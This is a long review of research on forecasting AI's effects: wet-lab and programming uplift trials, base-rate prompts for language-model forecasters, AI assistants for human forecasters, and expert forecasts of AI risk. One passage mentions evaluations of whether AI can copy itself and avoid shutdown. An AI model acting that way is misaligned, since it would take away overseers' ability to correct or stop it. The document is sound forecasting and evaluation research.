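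Before the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The table gives the median forecasts reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

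| | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8.2% | 16.2% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median biosecurity expert's forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Superforecasters were the most accurate about beginners both with and without language models, but mostly because they expected less of beginners in general. The virologists' median was 23.8 percentage points above the superforecasters' for beginners with language models and 21.8 points above for those without, so virologists and superforecasters hardly disagreed about how many points AI would add.

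Virologists may have found it hard to imagine working without the supervision that trainees usually get. The planners made a similar mistake even after consulting experts and running pilot tests, although they expected cell culture, one of the core tasks, to be harder than it was. A superforecaster who knew little about AI or virology could have done better by assuming that few beginners finish three difficult tasks in a row. However, a habit of giving low estimates would have had the same result. Superforecasters also gave lower estimates than experts on the XPT's AI benchmarks, and there it made them less accurate.

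The differences between the groups could also be due to chance. None was statistically significant, although the superforecasters still had the lowest medians in more than 75% of the random resamples Parry and colleagues drew from the forecasts. The trial also had only one main result, no matter how many people forecast it.

The trial measured success rates much more precisely than it measured how much AI helped. If 16.2% of such beginners could succeed with language models, a group of 77 would have four or fewer successes, as in the trial, only about 0.3% of the time. But so few people succeeded in either group that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between them runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes every ratio in the table. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

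Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. Of the beginners with language models, 68.8% succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55.3% of those without. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more beginners with language models than without reached the step. The researchers also combined the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. It gave a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with a plausible range of 0.69 to 2.35. If that estimate is right, the virologists gave the most accurate forecasts of how much AI multiplied success rates, even though their forecasts of the rates themselves were the least accurate.

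### What forecasters did with the result

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Three months later they told the forecasters the trial's result and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

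The small revisions are consistent with how forecasters said they would respond to other results. Their median forecast for the risk of an outbreak would be 0.7% if a repeat trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with language models and 5% without, and 1.3% if half of beginners succeeded. A tenfold rise in the success rate, from 5% to 50%, would therefore raise the risk only about fourfold, presumably because an outbreak also depends on someone having the motive, materials and opportunity.

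Nobody can tell from the 2028 outcome alone whether the revision improved accuracy, because forecasts of 0.2% and 0.3% earn almost identical Brier scores whether or not there is an outbreak. Forecasts of repeat trials are easier to check. After the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the success rate with language models was 7% for a 2026 repeat and 11% for a 2030 repeat. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. The forecasts were this close even though four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 13%, and newer models might do better. The forecasters had seen one another's answers, which can bring estimates together without making them more accurate.

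### Experienced programmers

The other trial tested people who already knew their work well. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on the large software projects used in the study. Each programmer listed real tasks from their project and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to be done with AI allowed or not allowed. When AI was allowed, the programmers mainly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

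The researchers gave 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts detailed information about the study and offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate forecast. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the average forecasts and the result were:

- Economists: 61 minutes with AI
- Machine learning experts: 62 minutes
- The programmers themselves: 76 minutes
- Measured result: 119 minutes

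After the study, the programmers still believed, wrongly, that AI had made them about 20% faster. Even so, they could tell long tasks from short ones, and their predictions of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

Becker and colleagues found evidence that several features of the setting contributed to the slowdown. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, much of the relevant knowledge wasn't written down, and programmers accepted fewer than 44% of AI's suggestions. They also spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. In preliminary tests, an AI agent working alone could often write the core of a solution but usually left out documentation or tests that the project required. A benchmark that checks only whether the code works could count this as a success, even though a programmer would still have to add the missing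 parts.

The 19% slowdown applies to early 2025 and isn't a sound estimate of AI's effect now. METR (2026) reported on a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the original study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero (38% less to 9% more, and 15% less to 9% more).

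These figures probably understate the speed-up. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from taking part. METR thinks AI probably speeds up programmers more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more. The economists and machine learning experts may therefore have expected a real gain too soon.

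### Bottlenecks and trends

One argument for using base rates is that forecasters tend to expect too much from many kinds of interventions. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, found that forecasters overestimated the effects of treatments on average, and that expertise in a field didn't make them more accurate. They collected 53,298 forecasts across 100 projects and had results for 66 of the projects. The average forecast was still quite predictive of the actual effect, so it seems better to shrink an expected benefit than to ignore it. These were social science projects, though, and their treatments don't improve every few months as AI does.

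Practical bottlenecks could explain why AI's benefits are often modest. In the laboratory trial, 42 of the 76 beginners without language models succeeded at cell culture, and five (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. If AI had guaranteed success at cell culture and changed nothing else, only about 12% would have completed all three, even if everyone had done as well on the other two tasks as those 42 people. A forecaster who looks at AI's progress on one part of a job can easily overestimate its effect on the whole job.

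Bottlenecks alone can't explain why the programmers got slower, because the programmers could have ignored AI whenever it didn't help. AI must have added work, or they must have used it on tasks where it slowed them down. They thought it was helping, so they had little reason to stop using it.

Those who favour trends would reply that the next model may remove a bottleneck. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory trial's transcripts and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* For one core task, the original data suggested that 56 beginners with language models had prepared correctly and that most of them then failed at the hands-on work. The researchers found that only 29 had followed a workable plan in their last attempt, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

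The 2025 models often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes. Nobody knows how many of the other participants would have succeeded with a correct plan. But part of the apparent lack of manual skill was really a lack of good advice, which better models can supply. Forecasters who expect only 7% in a 2026 repeat may be mistaking a weakness of the 2025 models for a lasting feature of laboratory work.

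AI's effect can also be large when people do the whole task on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The tasks came from biology benchmarks, so a steep rise in AI's own scores is more likely to improve the results of people who use it for these tasks than of people who use it in a laboratory.

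### How much two trials can show

The two trials are good evidence that forecasters don't always underestimate AI, but much weaker evidence that they generally overestimate its effects. Even if forecasts were as likely to be too high as too low, two independent trials would both come in below the forecasts a quarter of the time. Both trials also used models from mid-2025 or earlier. One studied beginners doing unfamiliar manual work, and the other studied experts working in code they knew very well. People with some experience who are working in unfamiliar code might benefit more.

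Forecasts of AI companies' revenue, which also depends on how people use AI, were far too low. But revenue measures what customers pay, and customers can overestimate how much a tool helps them, as the programmers did when they wrongly believed AI had saved them time. A forecaster might therefore be right to expect sales to grow fast and output to grow less. Choosing what to measure seems to matter at least as much as choosing between trends and base rates.

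The distinction between speed and value affects forecasts that haven't yet come due. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased the value of their work, as distinct from its speed. The two can differ because someone who uses AI to build an elaborate chart in an hour may have saved a day on something that hardly mattered. The median worker reported working three times as fast, but the medians for value were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. On one of the value questions, workers estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

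The workers' estimate for March 2025 falls within the months when Becker and colleagues measured a slowdown, though in different people doing different tasks. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether the gains they report in 2027 match their forecast of 2.5 times, but not whether those gains are real. A randomised trial could test that, but METR would first have to find enough programmers willing to work without AI. It is considering shorter experiments with higher pay.

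## Base-rate prompts given to AI forecasters and AI assistants

Randomised trials need willing people, and METR has had trouble finding them. Language models are easier to experiment on because a researcher can put one question to a model dozens of times, change a single sentence of the instructions each time, and score every answer. Researchers have used this method to test base-rate advice by itself, which the Good Judgment Project's trials couldn't do because they randomised whole packages of lessons.

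### Changing one instruction at a time

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, gave four language models 100 yes-or-no questions under 38 different prompts. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The questions resolved in December 2024, months after the models' training data ended. One asked whether X would declare bankruptcy in 2024, and another asked whether a French weather station would be warmer on 15 December than on 8 December.

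The control prompt asked only for a probability, and each of the other 37 changed that request in one way. The base-rate prompt first asked, "what is the historical frequency of similar events?" and then told the model to adjust that frequency for the details of the case. The frequency prompt asked, "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" The table shows how much these and some other prompts changed the average Brier score relative to the control. Negative numbers mean better accuracy.

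| What the prompt told the model to do | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would turn out this way | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate, then adjust | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Repeat the question before answering | −0.006 |
| Weigh several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Act as a superforecaster | −0.001 |
| Start from a prior and update it with each new fact | +0.030 |
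| Write five answers and pick the most promising | +0.033 |

The models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, so the frequency prompt improved accuracy by about 6% and the base-rate prompt by about 5%. These gains could be luck. With 37 prompts, about two would pass the usual 5% significance test even if none had any effect. To correct for this, Schoenegger and colleagues multiplied each p-value by the number of tests and divided it by its rank, counting from the smallest. The frequency prompt's test statistic implies a p-value of about 0.010, the third smallest of the 37, and the correction raises it to about 0.13. The base-rate prompt's p-value rises from about 0.04 to 0.25.

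The paper lists 0.13 and 0.25 as the uncorrected values and gives 0.77 for both prompts after correction, so it seems to have applied the correction twice. Neither prompt passes the significance test even with only one correction, but the evidence for them is not as weak as 0.77 suggests. Both prompts passed in a simpler analysis that treated every answer as independent, but that analysis is less convincing because four models answering the same 100 questions don't provide 400 separate tests.

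The prompt that told the model to repeat the question contained no advice about forecasting, yet its estimated gain was about half that of the base-rate prompt. "Reason step by step" did exactly as well as the base-rate prompt. If the three prompts help at all, it may be because the model writes something before it gives a number.

The base-rate prompt lowered the average forecast from 45.3% to 42.8%, which could also explain part of the gain. If 35% of the events had happened (an invented figure), lowering every forecast by 2.5 percentage points would have improved the score by about 0.0045, two-fifths of the measured gain, without any use of reference classes.

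### Prompts that did harm

Only two prompts had statistically significant effects after the corrections, and both made the forecasts worse. One of them, the "Bayesian reasoning" prompt, resembled the base-rate prompt. It instructed the model to start with a prior probability based on history or general knowledge, then give an updated probability for each new piece of information.

Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated Bayesian updating without doing the underlying reasoning. Counting the same evidence several times would produce this kind of error. Suppose the base rate is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and a model lists four facts that each double the odds. The odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If all four facts are signs of the same development, the odds should double only once, which gives 33%. The forecasts fit this explanation, since they were on average 20 points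 away from 50% under the Bayesian prompt and 13 under the control. A human forecaster who starts from a base rate and works through a list of recent AI news could make the same mistake.

In a second study, the team added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and tested 18 longer prompts on the same questions. Combining the base-rate and frequency prompts improved accuracy by only 0.004, and combining the base-rate prompt with step-by-step reasoning did not improve it. No prompt improved accuracy significantly in the main analysis. A prompt that superforecasters wrote, which asked for odds under several conditions, worsened accuracy by 0.023.

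### Newer models and economic experiments

These models were old by late 2026. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested newer ones, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra. The models read the plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and predicted the effect sizes. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, and each model forecast only results that came out after its reported knowledge cutoff.

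Vivalt also tried a prompt that told models to consider the relevant literature using a structured reference class, and another that told them to consider a mix of scenarios. Neither systematically improved accuracy across models. But when she reran the original prompt, the mean squared error fell by 8% for Claude Fable 5 and rose by 10% for GPT-5.1, so these tests could easily have missed a 5% improvement like the one in the earlier experiment.

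A base rate used alone did much worse than the models. For the 21 papers released from May 2026 onwards, predicting the average effect in the other papers gave a mean squared error of 0.035, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra. The other papers are a very crude reference class, since they cover topics as different as job searching and food waste, but the result shows that the details of a case can make a model's forecast much more accurate. A model may also look for comparable studies without being told to, in which case a reference-class prompt would add little.

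### Assistants for human forecasters

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested base-rate advice on people by giving them AI assistants. They recruited participants online in November 2023, and 991 remained after they excluded those who failed an attention check or never used their assistant. Each participant was randomly assigned one of three assistants:

- The careful assistant was GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to find reference classes, start from base rates, adjust for the case at hand and state its uncertainty.
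- The biased assistant was the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates.
- The control assistant was an older, weaker model with instructions not to forecast at all.

Everyone predicted six numbers for the end of December 2023. The table gives the average error for each question, measured in standard deviations of the control group's errors.

| Question | Control | Careful assistant | Biased assistant |
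|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin's hash rate (the computing power of its network) | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in operation | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI papers on a preprint server | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar–rouble exchange rate | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

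The careful assistant cut the average error by 24% and the biased one by 28%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with the careful assistant were more accurate on three questions, and people with the biased one on the other three.

The bitcoin question strongly affected the averages. Many participants seem to have confused the hash rate with bitcoin's price, which is a far smaller number. The biased assistant's users gave a median answer five orders of magnitude above the others, which was closer to the truth. Without that question, the careful assistant cut the error by 41% and the biased one by 29%, a statistically significant difference. Schoenegger and colleagues hadn't planned to leave the question out, but the apparent confusion is a good reason to consider the results with and without it. In the pooled forecasts, the biased assistant's group had the most accurate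 medians when the question was included and the least accurate when it was left out.

An assistant built to neglect base rates also helped forecasters, which suggests that advice about base rates was not the sole cause of the gains. Even with the bitcoin question excluded, the biased assistant's gain was about 70% of the careful one's. The remaining 30% probably overstates what base rates contributed, because the biased assistant was also overconfident and its instructions were meant to be harmful rather than neutral. The trial had no group using GPT-4 Turbo with ordinary instructions, so it is unknown how much the careful instructions added.

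Both successful assistants used a stronger model than the control assistant and, unlike it, would discuss numbers. Either difference could explain most of the gain. Participants didn't simply copy the assistants' numbers. When the researchers asked the assistants directly, the biased one overestimated the number of flights by 46%, yet its users were nearly exact on that question. Perhaps the conversation made them think harder or gave them a sense of the right order of magnitude. No group worked without AI, so some of the difference might come from the control assistant distracting people.

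The trial found no sign that forecasters' skill changed how much the careful assistant helped them. The assistant lowered the error of less skilled forecasters by 0.21, and its estimated effect on more skilled ones was almost identical. However, judging by the reported standard error, the 95% interval for the difference between the two effects runs from about −0.11 to 0.12, so the trial could easily have missed a difference half as large as the benefit. The measure of skill was also crude. It was based on participants' answers to three short questions and their guesses about how others would answer them, and the people it classed as skilled weren't significantly more accurate on the main questions. AI researchers would differ from these participants far more than the two groups differed from each other.

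### Forecasts of scientific advances

A base rate can mislead a model when the question is very specific. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on advances that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. One question asked whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a new kind of drug strengthens pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the side effects. GPT-5.4 answered no, partly because such a narrow finding had a low base rate. The finding did appear, and GPT-5.4 then answered yes to an altered, false version of the claim.

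The low base rate was reasonable for a made-up claim, but the researchers had built the questions from real results and altered versions of them, and the answer to about 43% of the yes-or-no questions was yes. A narrow description makes an event seem improbable, but someone's choice to ask about it can be evidence that it is likely. The same applies to AI milestones, since surveys tend to ask about those that researchers are already working towards.

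All six models did about as well as a coin toss on the yes-or-no questions, and all tended to date advances too late. The median error ranged from four months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. The design exaggerates this lateness because the test included only advances that had happened by March 2026, and left out any that the models forecast by then but that had not happened.

Wu and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with people on 100 AI-related advances, giving both the same background evidence. People answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and 67% of the multiple-choice questions, compared with 40%. They also dated the advances more accurately, equivalent to being off by about four months instead of six. But GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff was October 2023, and the researchers didn't compare newer models with people. Many of the advances had also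 already happened when the participants answered. The researchers told them to skip any they recognised, but participants could have absorbed the field's recent progress without remembering a particular paper.

This test covers AI milestones, because it includes records on AI benchmarks, but it didn't vary base-rate instructions. For one forward-looking question, the models had to predict when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a computer-use benchmark, would reach 83%. The best score was 79.6% in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 83% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

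### AI forecasters and superforecasters in late 2026

AI forecasters now seem roughly level with superforecasters on ordinary questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, the benchmark that supplied the questions for the 2025 prompt experiment. Astral Codex Ten goes further, saying that the best specialised systems equal or beat top humans and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

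Good Judgment, which competes with these systems for clients, disputes the claim. It objects that the superforecasters' answers date from 2024 and that many of the questions are poor tests of judgment. Some can be answered from sports or climate records, it says, whereas its clients ask about new situations with little data. It also suspects that AI systems copy prediction markets. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen.

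A *Financial Times* test of forecasts about American interest rates, which Good Judgment cites, supports the same conclusion. The AI system did about as well as the market, and its explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a 92% forecast still had a Brier score of only 0.006, compared with zero for a 100% forecast. It would take many such decisions to show that superforecasters are more accurate than the market.

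Good Judgment also says that Metaculus's professional forecasters have beaten AI systems by a large margin in every quarterly contest. Metaculus's summer 2026 results weaken that argument, because the professionals' lead could easily have been due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new comparison with superforecasters for the autumn, which should at least replace the 2024 answers.

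Parity on ordinary questions may not extend to AI milestones. Astral Codex Ten reports that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. The essay suggests that the usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly may work less well for AI than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling. It also gives the opposing view that these errors amount to one large error, because AI capabilities tend to advance together.

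A prompt may not easily correct the problem. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that an AI forecaster prompted to adopt the views of people who expect fast progress raises its estimates on all AI questions without working out what those views imply.

### From a model to a human expert

A prompt can change a model's forecast for reasons that don't apply to a person. A model that has to answer at once may do no written reasoning, so almost any instruction that makes it write more could help. An expert has usually thought about the subject long before the survey. Models also process the instruction again with each question, whereas an expert may skim it, disagree with it or forget it partway through the survey.

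People and models also make different errors. Base-rate advice is meant for people who are absorbed in the details of a case, like Kahneman's curriculum team. The models in the 2025 experiment mostly gave forecasts near 50%, which looks more like a lack of information than too much confidence in a plan. An expert who gives a milestone a 90% chance has much further to move, so a base rate might help that expert more than it helped the models, but it might also do more harm if the expert had good reasons for the forecast.

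For the same reason, the failure of reference-class prompts on newer models doesn't show that they would fail on people. A model may already consider similar cases by default, while Kahneman's expert knew the record of similar cases but didn't use it until someone asked. To find out whether AI experts behave more like the model or him, researchers would have to give some of them the base-rate question and others an equally long task with no forecasting advice, such as restating the forecasting question in their own words.

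## Whether the methods still help experts who know the current state of AI

A base-rate prompt adds nothing for experts who already use the record of similar cases. But close knowledge of AI could keep experts from thinking of that record, as with Kahneman's curriculum expert, and then those who know the latest models best would gain most from the prompt.

A prompt could also make a good forecast worse. Suppose that 20% of similar milestones arrived by their deadline, and that the details of the present case alone would suggest 80%. An expert who gives both equal weight forecasts 50%. If a survey then shows this expert the 20% figure and they move halfway towards it, their forecast falls to 35%, which gives the details of the case only a quarter of the weight.

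Someone who has often seen METR's graph of time horizons may learn nothing from seeing it again. But an instruction to extend the curve might have helped Benjamin Todd, who follows AI closely and still made forecasts in early 2025 as if benchmark scores rose linearly.

Informed experts can still make very different forecasts. Sarma and colleagues note that in a 2025 LEAP survey, a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. The two groups may have started from different base rates, or adjusted the same base rate differently.

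No published randomised trial appears to have given these methods to AI experts and scored their forecasts against outcomes. Among the nearest studies, the Good Judgment Project used volunteers who were mostly not specialists. AI Impacts randomised the wording of its questions, but nobody has yet scored the forecasts by wording. LEAP's scored comparisons are between groups of people rather than methods.

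Even in the Good Judgment Project, it is uncertain whether training helped newcomers. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reanalysed data from 413 newcomers and, like Chang and colleagues, found no statistically significant benefit from training.

### Experts who heard about a failed pilot

The closest randomised evidence on experts comes from political science. Researchers asked 280 academics and policy staff, recruited through institutions in the United States and Pakistan, to forecast the results of a field trial in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, Pakistan. In the trial, politicians recorded phone messages for constituents, and some messages included a question that people could answer by pressing a key. The calls had no significant effect on people's opinions of the politician or the government, either in this trial or in an earlier pilot.

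The participants expected much larger effects than the trial found, often more than five times as large. They had reason to be more cautious, because about a third to a half of the randomised trials that three leading political science journals published from 2012 to 2021 found no significant main effect, and people in the field would have read many of them.

The researchers randomly varied what they told participants and the order of the questions. Forecasts of the effects hardly changed when participants were told that a pilot had taken place, or when they were first asked how many households would take part. The household question was meant to remind them that few people usually respond to such programmes. It was a weak base-rate prompt because it pointed to a common reason for failure but gave no record of past failures.

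News of the pilot's null result did change the forecasts of participation. People who had seen it expected 5 percentage points fewer households to pick up the phone and 8 points fewer to answer the question. Participants had, on average, overestimated how many would answer, so the lower forecast was more accurate there, but it was less accurate for picking up, which they had underestimated.

The researchers also split participants by their self-reported familiarity with research on information technology and government. After seeing the null result, participants unfamiliar with this research lowered their forecast for answering the question by 16 points. Those familiar with it lowered theirs by 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. The information helped the people who knew less, contrary to the idea that specialists have the most to gain.

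That split is suggestive, but it appeared for only one of the two participation questions and relies on participants' ratings of their own familiarity. Unlike the others, those who saw the null result had already forecast the trial's effects, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of seeing the result from the effect of question order.

The specialists may also have had a sensible reason to ignore the pilot. A team that expands a programme after a failed pilot has often changed it first, and someone who knows the field would expect this. AI experts can similarly argue that a new model may reach a milestone that earlier models missed, and new models often do remove the old obstacle. A single pilot is much weaker evidence than a base rate from many cases, so the specialists might have responded more to a long record of failures.

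### Which kinds of expertise help

DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, tested whether experts who know more about a subject forecast more accurately. In their experiment, nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, each under one of 18 incentives, such as a bonus, a donation to charity or a comparison with other people. The forecasters saw the results for three of the incentives and predicted the average score for each of the other 15.

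Among the 208 academics who took part, no measure of expertise predicted greater accuracy. Full professors did slightly worse than assistant professors, and the least-cited group did best. Economists who specialised in human behaviour did no better than other economists. Academics who had written a paper about a particular incentive were no more accurate about that incentive, and the data rule out a reduction in error of more than about 5% of the average.

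In DellaVigna and Pope's study, the academics made smaller errors than undergraduates, business students and online workers, but they were no better at ranking the incentives from least to most effective. The typical person in each group produced a ranking that had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true one. The non-experts' main problem was the overall level of their forecasts. A quarter of the online workers gave forecasts that were at least 200 points too low on average, perhaps because the sliders on the answer form started near the low end, while almost none of the academics were that far off.

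A base rate mostly corrects forecasts that are too high or too low overall. Telling the online workers the average score across all the incentives would have removed much of their error. The academics had less of this kind of error, so in this experiment a base rate would probably have helped experts less than non-experts.

AI experts may be different, because they have made errors of level themselves, as on the XPT's benchmarks. Knowledge of AI also goes out of date within months, whereas what an economist learned about bonuses ten years ago still applies. A machine learning professor who hasn't looked at recent results may know less about the current state of AI than a student who uses the models every day.

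DellaVigna and Pope found that a short test predicted forecasters' accuracy better than their CVs did. The test was to estimate the result for a bonus of 4 cents per 100 points, which forecasters could do by drawing a curve through the known results for zero, 1 and 10 cents. For every 100 points of extra accuracy on this question, online workers were about 31 points more accurate on the other incentives, students 24 points and academics 10. A similar test might therefore distinguish less well among AI experts than among the public.

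### What moves people who follow AI closely

Studies of AI forecasters have mostly measured what changes their minds, and can't show whether those changes improved accuracy. In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. The worried participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

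Over the eight-week project, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's small drop was partly due to events outside the project, since three of the six who lowered their forecasts credited the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

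Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the lack of movement. It seems to be partly due to their different reference classes. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried group started from how often the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, has driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Prompting them to "start from the base rate" would probably have led each group to use the same class again.

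The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer would, in expectation, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Progress in many other AI capabilities mattered less. This result is more discouraging for forecasts of catastrophe than for forecasts of milestones, on which the groups sometimes agreed. For example, their median probabilities that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 were 88% and 90%.

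Evidence about capabilities had more influence when it was more closely related to the question. In a pilot survey soon after the release of GPT-5, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast for some two-year period before 2029. The specialists' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When told to assume that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the specialists gave 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%.

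Almost all of the movement came from the superforecasters. The specialists may have moved little because they had already allowed for such a result, but there were only eight of them, and a median can stay the same while individuals move in opposite directions. The question was also hypothetical, and people may not react to a real result as they say they would.

Neither group thought it would learn much from AI beating humans on RE-Bench, whose machine learning tasks take about a day, because many participants already expected this by 2027. Probability theory limits how much an expected result can change a forecast. If $A$ is the event and $E$ is the evidence, then

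$$P(A \mid E) \le \frac{P(A)}{P(E)}.$$

An expert who gives the acceleration a 20% chance and the RE-Bench result a 90% chance can't go above 22% for the acceleration after seeing the result. If the expert had given the result a 50% chance, the limit would be 40%. A method that mainly supplies information will therefore do little for people who already expect that information, even if it helps others.

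### Experts who were behind the state of AI

Experts in a subject may know little about what AI can already do in it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Participants forecast when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, and most expected this after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

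Only participants who had followed AI in some detail could have known that it was getting close. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert virologist on the test. Matching a top team is harder than beating the median individual, but someone who knew how that model had performed would have had little reason to expect a wait of five years or more.

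The error also affected forecasts of risk. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. By the experts' own estimates, then, news of o3's result should have raised the forecast about fivefold. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters after August 2025, the median was still 0.3%, even though their question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two groups were different and the later one may not have known about o3, but it is another reason to doubt that experts revise their forecasts as they say they will.

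For experts like these, a current baseline might improve forecasts more than advice about reference classes or trends. It would also be a different kind of treatment from that advice, so if a prompt includes both recent scores and a base rate, any gain in accuracy might come entirely from the scores.

### Ajeya Cotra's reviews of her own forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, knows the current state of AI about as well as anyone and has published several reviews of her own forecasts. In January 2026, she reviewed her forecasts for 2025 in Planned Obsolescence. They were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and far too low on revenue. She had expected about $17 billion for the three leading AI companies, and the actual figure was $30.5 billion. Telling her to expect more from AI would have improved her revenue forecast but worsened most of her benchmark forecasts.

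Cotra then forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be above 15 hours. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a reported horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. She started from the trend since 2019, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised the figure in case recent progress was faster. Her forecast implies that the horizon would double about every 174 days after Claude Opus 4.5's release.

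Less than two months later, she thought the forecast was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. She knew the measurement was very uncertain, so she also looked at the tasks. Of the 19 that would take a person more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once.

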